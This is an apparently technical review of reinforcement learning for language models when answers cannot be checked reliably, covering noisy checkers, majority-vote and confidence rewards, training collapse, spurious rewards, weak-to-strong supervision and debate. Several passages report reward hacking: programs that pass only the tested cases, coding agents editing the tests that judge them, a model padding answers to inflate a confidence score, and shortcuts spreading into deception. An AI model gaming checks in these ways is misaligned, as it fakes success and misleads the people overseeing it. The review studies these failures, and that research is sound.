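On a set of simpler integrals, the Qwen judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the model kept improving. An error rate like this can be harmless or ruinous depending on how often the model succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $e$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The share of rewarded outputs that are right is

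$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)e}$$

Leaving aside formatting mistakes, the model solved about 54% of the integrals at the start, so this formula gives 91%. The same checker would do far worse on harder problems. The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer.

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded outputs that are right, if 2% of wrong answers pass | If 10% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 91% |
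| 10% | 85% | 53% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% |

If a model succeeds 1% of the time, for example, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. If the checker accepts all the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones, it accepts 198 wrong answers, and only about a third of the rewarded outputs are right. The problem is worst on unsolved questions, where a checker would be most useful.

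How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random. If every wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing each time, the average reward is 0.02 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. With a KL penalty and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then puts more than 99% of its probability on right answers. But if the 2% of wrong answers that pass are all of one kind, and that kind always passes, it gets the same reward as a right answer. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so the optimal policy is right only about a third of the time, and a smaller $\beta$ does not help.

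### Passing the tests without doing the task

Program tests tend to have systematic errors of this kind. A test suite covers a limited number of cases, so a program that handles only those cases passes every time. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with an invented explanation passes a check on the final result just as sound reasoning does. They also describe coding systems that can change the files around them, including the tests used to judge their work.

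Two of the experiments described earlier measured the consequences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, people became worse at judging its programs, though the dispute about bugs in that study also applies to this result. Højmark and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on tests followed its grader's supposed wishes far more than the ordinary version did. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that shortcuts learned in training can spread to other tasks and develop into deception, sometimes surviving later safety training.

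More tests, and tests that the model can't see or change, make such shortcuts harder for the model to find. But as with the filters in *LADDER*, developers can close only the gaps they know about.

### Where checking runs out

The generation-verification gap does not always exist. Checking that a route is valid takes moments, but checking that it is the shortest can be as hard as finding it, which is why RiVER uses comparisons instead. A failed proof search is also ambiguous, because when AlphaProof runs out of time, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard to prove.

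Other checks, like the laboratory test for tuberculosis, are reliable but too slow or expensive to run on every rollout. Guo and colleagues report that in software engineering, long evaluation times kept them from using reinforcement learning widely, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on its predecessor.

A correct check can also miss qualities that users care about. The version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on rule-based rewards sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, because the reward for accuracy didn't depend on readability. Adding a reward for the share of words in the right language fixed much of this but made the model slightly less accurate. For writing and other general requests, Guo and colleagues had no reliable check, so they used reward models. They used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led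 to reward hacking. In mathematics, Lean can certify that a proof is correct but not that it is interesting or beautiful, and Hubert and colleagues say it is an open question how to give a system a sense of these qualities.

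## The model's own confidence and agreement as the target

When answers can't be checked automatically, the model's own outputs can still provide some evidence of what is correct. A model that answers the same algebra question 64 times might give the right answer 25 times and split the other 39 among a dozen wrong ones. A training program can then treat the most common answer as if it were known to be correct. Or it can reward outputs that the model produced with high confidence, without comparing answers. Both rewards come from probabilities the model already has. Researchers call this label-free or unsupervised reinforcement learning.

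### From pseudo-labels to votes

The idea of training a model on its own predictions is older than language models. According to He and colleagues, today's methods go back to work on entropy minimisation from 2004 and on pseudo-labels from 2013. Entropy minimisation trains a classifier to be more certain about unlabelled examples. Pseudo-labelling trains it on its own guesses about those examples, as if a person had supplied them.

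Voting gives a better guess than a single sample if the model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 55% of the time. A majority vote over 9 samples is right 62% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right 84% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 45% of the time, these figures fall to 38% and 16%, so adding samples makes a wrong result more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

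Earlier methods trained on majority answers for one or a few rounds. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, moved the vote inside reinforcement learning, so that the current model votes again at every step. For $N$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ with final answers $\mathrm{ans}(y_i)$, the majority-vote reward is

$$r(y_i)=\mathbb 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\hat a],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=a]$$

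The main runs use 64 rollouts per question for the vote and train on 32 of them with GRPO. The training questions are the benchmark's own questions without the answers, which is why the method's name refers to test time. The table shows accuracy before and after separate training on each benchmark. AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

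| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science, where a missing fact will not turn up however often the model votes.

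On AIME 2024, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the right answer for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as one reason why training works anyway. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten rollouts give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 7. The vote picks 3, but seven of the ten rewards are correct, because seven wrong answers differ from 3 and receive a reward of 0.

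That explanation is weaker than it sounds. In this example, the update reinforces only two rollouts, both wrong, and makes the single right one less likely. Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be 90% accurate but would teach the model nothing. The gains on AIME more likely come from problems where the vote was right, or from changes that carry over between problems.

### Rewarding confidence directly

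Voting needs short answers that software can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this by scoring the whole output with a quantity called self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, uses it as the only reward in GRPO. For an output $o$ of $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal V$,

$$\text{self-certainty}(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_t\big)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

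Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.32, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93. Swapping the probabilities of the first and last tokens changes neither number. Unlike cross-entropy loss, the formula doesn't depend on which token is right.

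Other rewards are also based on the model's confidence. The token-level entropy reward is $-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(p_t)$, where the entropy $H(p_t)$ is low when one token has most of the probability. The trajectory-level entropy reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model sampled, and the probability reward is the product of those tokens' probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards:

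| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better on the two programming tests, although the training data contained no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to the longer explanations the model learned to write before its code.

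They also tried a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. Around step 100, the policy learned to raise the average confidence by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the policy prevented this in their runs.

### Sharpening

Both kinds of reward concentrate probability on outputs the model already favours, which He and colleagues call sharpening. The closed-form optimum with a KL penalty makes this precise for the majority-vote reward. Majority outputs earn 1 and all others earn 0, so if the majority answer has a total probability of $p$, the optimum gives it

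$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e$, or about 2.7, if training reaches the optimum and the next round starts from there. The last column assumes that the majority answer is wrong and the right answer was initially slightly less likely.

| Round | Share of the majority answer | Share of a right answer that started second |
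|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The same reward raises accuracy on this question from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but lowers it from 35% to 4% if the right answer was initially the second most common.

He and colleagues use this to prove a convergence theorem under two assumptions. The majority answer to each question must stay the same throughout training, which they expect with enough rollouts, and its share must rise at every step. The share then approaches 1 geometrically, at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, and outputs with other answers disappear. Outputs with the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the model still reaches that answer through the same variety of solutions. The stated rate fits updates that reach the optimum better than it fits real training, which takes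 one partial step per batch, because a share that rises at every step could still level off below 1.

Under the first assumption, every question would keep its initial majority answer, so accuracy on the training questions would end exactly at the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. But when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote over 16 samples. Other runs end far below their starting point. Votes must therefore change during training, and an update on one question must affect the answers to others.

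### Rise and fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward. When they trained it on two sets of competition problems, it scored as well on other competitions as a model trained on true answers. On the larger *DAPO* set, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote near-random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

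A model that answers "1" to every question earns a perfect score, because the reward depends only on whether a rollout matches other rollouts for the same question. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small validation set with true answers to find when accuracy peaks, so the method still needs some labels.

He et al. tested how general the pattern is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the *DAPO* problems and measured accuracy on AIME and AMC. Training with a majority-vote reward at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They also tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five label-free rewards. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

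The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- The probability reward made answers very short, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over tokens, and a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average.

To see whether training ever corrects a wrong answer, He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already favoured.

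In runs of 600 steps each, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half that after training on 512. They therefore consider it safe to use these rewards on small test sets, and a run on the 40 AMC problems did stay stable.

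Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting later gained more from training on true answers. Time to collapse can therefore help compare models before that training. Measuring it requires no labels, and for these seven models it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all on true answers.

### Tests on more model families

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen with Llama on mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority voting on 1,024 problems helped only the models that had received extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. Training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting, even with the changing scorer that had looked safe to Zhao and colleagues.

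Zuo and colleagues report Llama gains that seem to conflict with this, but they tested their models on the same questions they trained them on. Rahman and colleagues tested on separate benchmarks, which is harder.

They attribute the difference between model families to whether a model's written reasoning supports its final answer. Another language model judged that Llama often reached right answers through reasoning that did not justify them. Llama also reached high training rewards quickly without improving much elsewhere. To test this explanation, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Majority voting then improved the model if this earlier training had included worked reasoning, but not if it had included only final solutions to the same problems. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the worked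 reasoning but could not replace it.

The experiment is good evidence that preparation matters more than the choice of reward. It still relies on labels, but at an earlier stage, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to correct final answers.

### Why many problems collapse together

Sharpening each question separately cannot explain why a model gives the same answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simple model in which $N$ questions each have two possible answers, + and −. Question $i$ has the logit

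$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone and $v$ is shared by all of them. The shared part could be a bias towards short answers or towards a particular number. $\lambda$ measures how strongly it affects each question. If + has probability $p$ and three rollouts vote, the average push on the logit is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at $p=0.5$ and favours whichever answer is ahead.

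Each $u_i$ changes only when its own question comes up, so it receives a $1/N$ share of the training, while every question pushes $v$. If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then moves $v$ slightly towards +, questions leaning towards + push harder and those leaning towards − push back less, provided their $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79 in this model, so the imbalance grows. Once most questions have settled outside that range, a further nudge to $v$ shrinks instead.

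Training is therefore a race between each question settling on its own answer and the shared bias taking over. More questions make the settling slower but don't slow the bias. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^{*}/F(a)\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance nudge, $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence and $F^{*}\approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a model that initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time collapses above roughly 900 questions. At 75%, the threshold is about 18,000.

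The formula fits the jump that He and colleagues saw between 128 and 512 problems, though nobody has measured $\lambda$ for their model. Ding tested the mechanism on a small transformer and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, while restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked runs by risk, but its predictions of whether a run would collapse were no better than always guessing "yes". A bonus for varied answers across a batch stopped the drift towards one answer, but the network then collapsed in a different collective way and accuracy still suffered.

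### Buying labels and discounting weak votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, blame unstable training on wrong majority answers. When they removed every question whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable. This is compatible with Ding's account. If a model drifts towards answering "1" to every question, this filter removes the questions where "1" is the majority answer but wrong.

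The filter needs the true answers, so Wang and colleagues looked for the questions where buying an answer helps most. They compare the advantages $A$ that the true answer would give with the advantages $\tilde A$ from the vote, and measure the gap $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$. Take 17 × 24 again, with four rollouts that answer 398, 398, 408 and 418:

| Rollout's answer | Advantage from the vote (398) | Advantage from the truth (408) |
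|---|---|---|
| 398 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 398 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 408 | −1 | +1.73 |
| 418 | −1 | −0.58 |

The gap is 3.55. It would be 2 if no rollout had reached 408, because the true advantages would all be zero, and 0 if the vote had been right. A label therefore helps most when some rollouts already reach the right answer but the majority vote picks a different one.

This gap can't be computed without the correct label, so CARE uses two small classifiers to predict it from the rollouts. It keeps the votes that look reliable, buys labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE beat plain majority voting across several model families and came much closer to the performance of full supervision. The method suits questions whose answers can be bought, such as a diagnosis that a paid lab test can confirm, but not open problems.

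*RESTRAIN* tries to get more out of the votes without buying anything. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, make three changes to majority voting:

1. Every answer counts as a possible label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes.
2. If the leading answer has too few votes, all rewards for that question become zero and every rollout's advantage falls by the same amount $\delta$.
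3. Questions on which the starting model disagreed with itself get smaller updates throughout training.

If three answers get 8, 5 and 3 of 16 votes, plain voting gives them advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Rewarding each answer by its vote share instead gives advantages of +0.12, −0.07 and −0.20. This still reinforces the leading answer but penalizes the runner-up far less, so the runner-up could still overtake it later.

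The second change probably helps mainly by ignoring weak votes. Lowering every advantage by the same amount has no effect on average when the samples are fresh, for the same reason that equal rewards give the model no direction.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 *DAPO* problems. The first column of scores averages four mathematics tests.

| Training signal | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM | GPQA | Average of all six |
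|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 58.3 | 32.2 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote | 40.0 | 59.4 | 33.6 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 80.9 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| True answers | 49.0 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN clearly beats plain voting, and its overall average almost matches that of training on true answers. But it comes this close only because of MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test, where it scores seven points higher than training on true answers. In mathematics, the subject it trained on, it scores about three points lower. On a second model, its overall average is 35.8, compared with 39.6 for training on true answers.

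Two other remedies change what the vote or the confidence score measures. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information from external tools to correct a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) still relies only on the model's own information, but it replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between rollouts at different certainty levels.

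### Rewards that carry no information

A model's score can rise even when the rewards carry no information about correctness, so a gain from label-free training does not by itself show that the votes or the confidence were useful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used true answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote a gain of 24.6 points for rewarding wrong answers and 16.4 points for rewarding only the format.

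Random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, so something else must explain the gain. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move a probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before its updates stop. A token at 0.9 would reach the maximum probability of 1 before it rose by 20%, so the upper limit never stops it. Over many random updates, this favours tokens that were already likely.

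Training reinforced Qwen 2.5's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and answers with code were more often correct.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60% of each question. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2% on LiveMathBench, a test newer than the model.

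Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. On these problems, rewards based on the true answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers.

The memorisation is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the gains. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* reports that gains have also been found on models outside the Qwen family, and considers the question open because the studies differ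 in prompts, models and clipping.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how such training might switch a model towards stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards and strings of random tokens as questions, and found that the result depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. An instruction can evidently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

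Part of the reported gain may also come from how the untrained model's accuracy was measured. *Spurious Rewards* reports 49.4%, but according to Graphcore Research's review of the paper, critics measured 64.3%. From that higher starting point, random rewards would add 6.5 points and rewards based on true answers would add 14.2. Wu and colleagues found that a chat template, the fixed formatting around a question, sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, so much of the apparent learning is recovery from that drop.

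A convincing label-free result now needs several controls:

- a run with random rewards on the same model and questions;
- test questions that are newer than the model or freshly generated;
- models from more than one family;
- a starting score with the best available prompt, including worked examples;
- a run long enough to reveal a collapse, with a stopping rule that the developers state in advance.

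Few of the results above meet all of these. The best evidence that votes carry information comes from outside the Qwen family. Random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse, while majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive reasoning training, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

### Learning, or better use of what was there

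Much of the improvement seems to come from the model making better use of skills it already had. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing at something other than mathematics. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average answer to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, which suggests that it had learned to end its answers sooner.

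Other starting scores support the same conclusion. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. It had started so low because it produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format. The second model in the RESTRAIN study scored 8.6% on MMLU-STEM before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The evidence that models learn from this training is that they improve on problems they did not train on. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its accuracy also rose on the others. In work by He and colleagues, training on AMC without answers raised accuracy on AIME, and Intuitor's mathematics training improved programming. Sharpening individual answers cannot explain these gains, because training used no votes on the new problems.

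Accuracy can rise on unseen problems even when the majority votes used for training are wrong, so transfer does not prove that the model learned any mathematics from the votes. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and its accuracy on AIME and AMC still rose. They also trained on six problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, one at a time, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the model's answers to them were already easy to change. If wrong labels help about as much as right ones, the update is probably changing a general habit, such as finishing the calculation or using the expected format.

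Training on majority votes can still let a model solve problems it used to get wrong, because habits reinforced on some questions carry over to others. Suppose training on easy questions reinforces careful algebra, and on a harder question this raises the right answer from 30% of rollouts to 45%, above a wrong answer at 40%. The right answer now wins the vote, so training reinforces it. This would explain how Zuo and colleagues exceeded the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote, which sharpening the answers to each question separately could not do. It works only if the right answer is already common enough to overtake the leading wrong answer. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 rollouts contain a right answer only 6% of the time, and a single right answer wins the vote only if no wrong answer comes up twice.

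## Judges who know less than the model

Unlike votes and confidence scores, a judge adds information from outside the model, but on hard questions the only available judge may be less capable than the model being trained. Developers who want a model to check research mathematics might have to rely on labels from students or last year's model, and some of those labels will be wrong. If a judge is right on 70% of questions, a model that copies its labels perfectly is also right on 70%. Four methods aim to exceed the judge's accuracy, each relying on a different assumption in place of ground truth.

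### Training on the weak judge's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with models on both sides:

1. Train a small model on true answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on true answers, to find the ceiling.

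They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or two thirds. It would have recovered none if it had scored no higher than the supervisor.

The method assumes that the student already learned the task in its earlier training and that the supervisor's errors are hard to predict. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. If its errors follow no pattern, the right answer is the more probable label on every question, and a student that always picks the more probable label could get every question right. The chess models that outplayed the weak players they imitated benefited from the same effect. But if the supervisor approves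 every long answer, the student will probably learn to do the same, because that pattern is easy to learn.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% with closer ones | passing labels through models of intermediate size |
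| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | unsupervised training on text first |

The confidence reward reinforces the student's predictions even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It is related to entropy minimisation, so it helps only where the student's most probable answer tends to be right.

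The weakest result, on preferences, is the most relevant to reinforcement learning, because a reward model has to make exactly these predictions.

Students much stronger than their supervisors also tended to improve at first and then get worse, as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly recommends, based on theory, using a good weak model and not training the strong one for too long.

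Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their tests may be too easy. The pretraining text contains human-level answers to such tasks, so the skill may be easy to elicit. Future models may also be much better at predicting human errors than the student models in these tests were at predicting a small model's errors.

More recent results depend heavily on who chooses the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it by themselves for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

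One of the agents' methods estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. If the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time picks B, the combined probability of A is still 0.73.

The 97% needs a large qualification, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learned each time how much of the gap they had recovered. True answers therefore guided the search for a method, even though the student never trained on them. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. But the researchers gained only half a point, which is within the noise, when they tried the Bayesian method on Anthropic's production data with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect they drew out the model's own opinions poorly.

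### Labels that predict one another

If the strong model already has the right concept, the weak labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label whole datasets without outside supervision. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels that best predict one another. Unlike majority voting, which compares several answers to one question, ICM compares labels across many questions.

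For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Each term in the sum is the log-probability that the pretrained model assigns to one label given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

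Suppose there are three solutions to school math problems. If the labels match correctness and the model predicts each label from the other two with probability 0.9, the log probabilities sum to −0.32. If the labels are random and each has probability 0.5, the sum is −2.08. Labeling every solution true might be the most predictable option, with a sum of −0.03 if each label has probability 0.99. The penalty for contradictions is meant to rule this out.

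There are too many combinations of labels for 1,000 examples to try them all, so the software searches step by step. It starts by labeling about eight examples at random. Then it repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise $U$ and, early in the search, often keeps changes that lower $U$ slightly, which helps it escape from a bad start.

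Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on true labels for spotting common misconceptions and checking school mathematics. For judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels worked better than crowd workers' labels. People are poor at deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators averaged 60% on this task, while ICM reached 80%, the same as with true labels.

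Wen and colleagues also used the method to fit a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from a reward model, so they don't reflect flaws that the scoring model can't detect.

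ICM can find only concepts that already give the model a natural way to sort the examples. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM predicted this reader's choices no better than chance, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

The problem is worse when another concept is more prominent than the intended one, because the labels then look coherent but are wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods, including a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. They added a line to mathematics problems in which a character agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On statements from a political fact-checking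 site, nearly every method sorted by political leaning, even when prompted for factual correctness. A developer without true labels would have no obvious way to notice these errors.

For questions about values, the concept most prominent in the model may be the one we want. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM's labels worked as well as real survey answers for predicting opinions in different countries (71.7% versus 71.2%). But compared with using no examples, predictions did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil.

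### Two models argue before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner. As in self-play in Go, the contest is zero-sum and the opponents are evenly matched. The result still depends on the judge's opinion, but each model is rewarded for showing the judge the other's mistakes.

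A judge who can't multiply two-digit numbers can follow an argument against the claim that 17 × 24 is 398 without knowing the right answer. The opponent can point out that 24 is a multiple of 3, so the product must be too, but 398 is not, because its digits add up to 20, which is not a multiple of 3.

Truth is the winning strategy only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The opponent can find the flaw in a false answer. A long argument may contain an error that neither side can locate, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem.
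- It can reduce the flaw to a step that the judge is able to check.
- The judge recognises the flaw on seeing it, a condition that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) emphasises.
- Invented flaws in a correct answer don't persuade the judge.

Early experiments favoured debate mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it, with or without a critic. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

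| Debater | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

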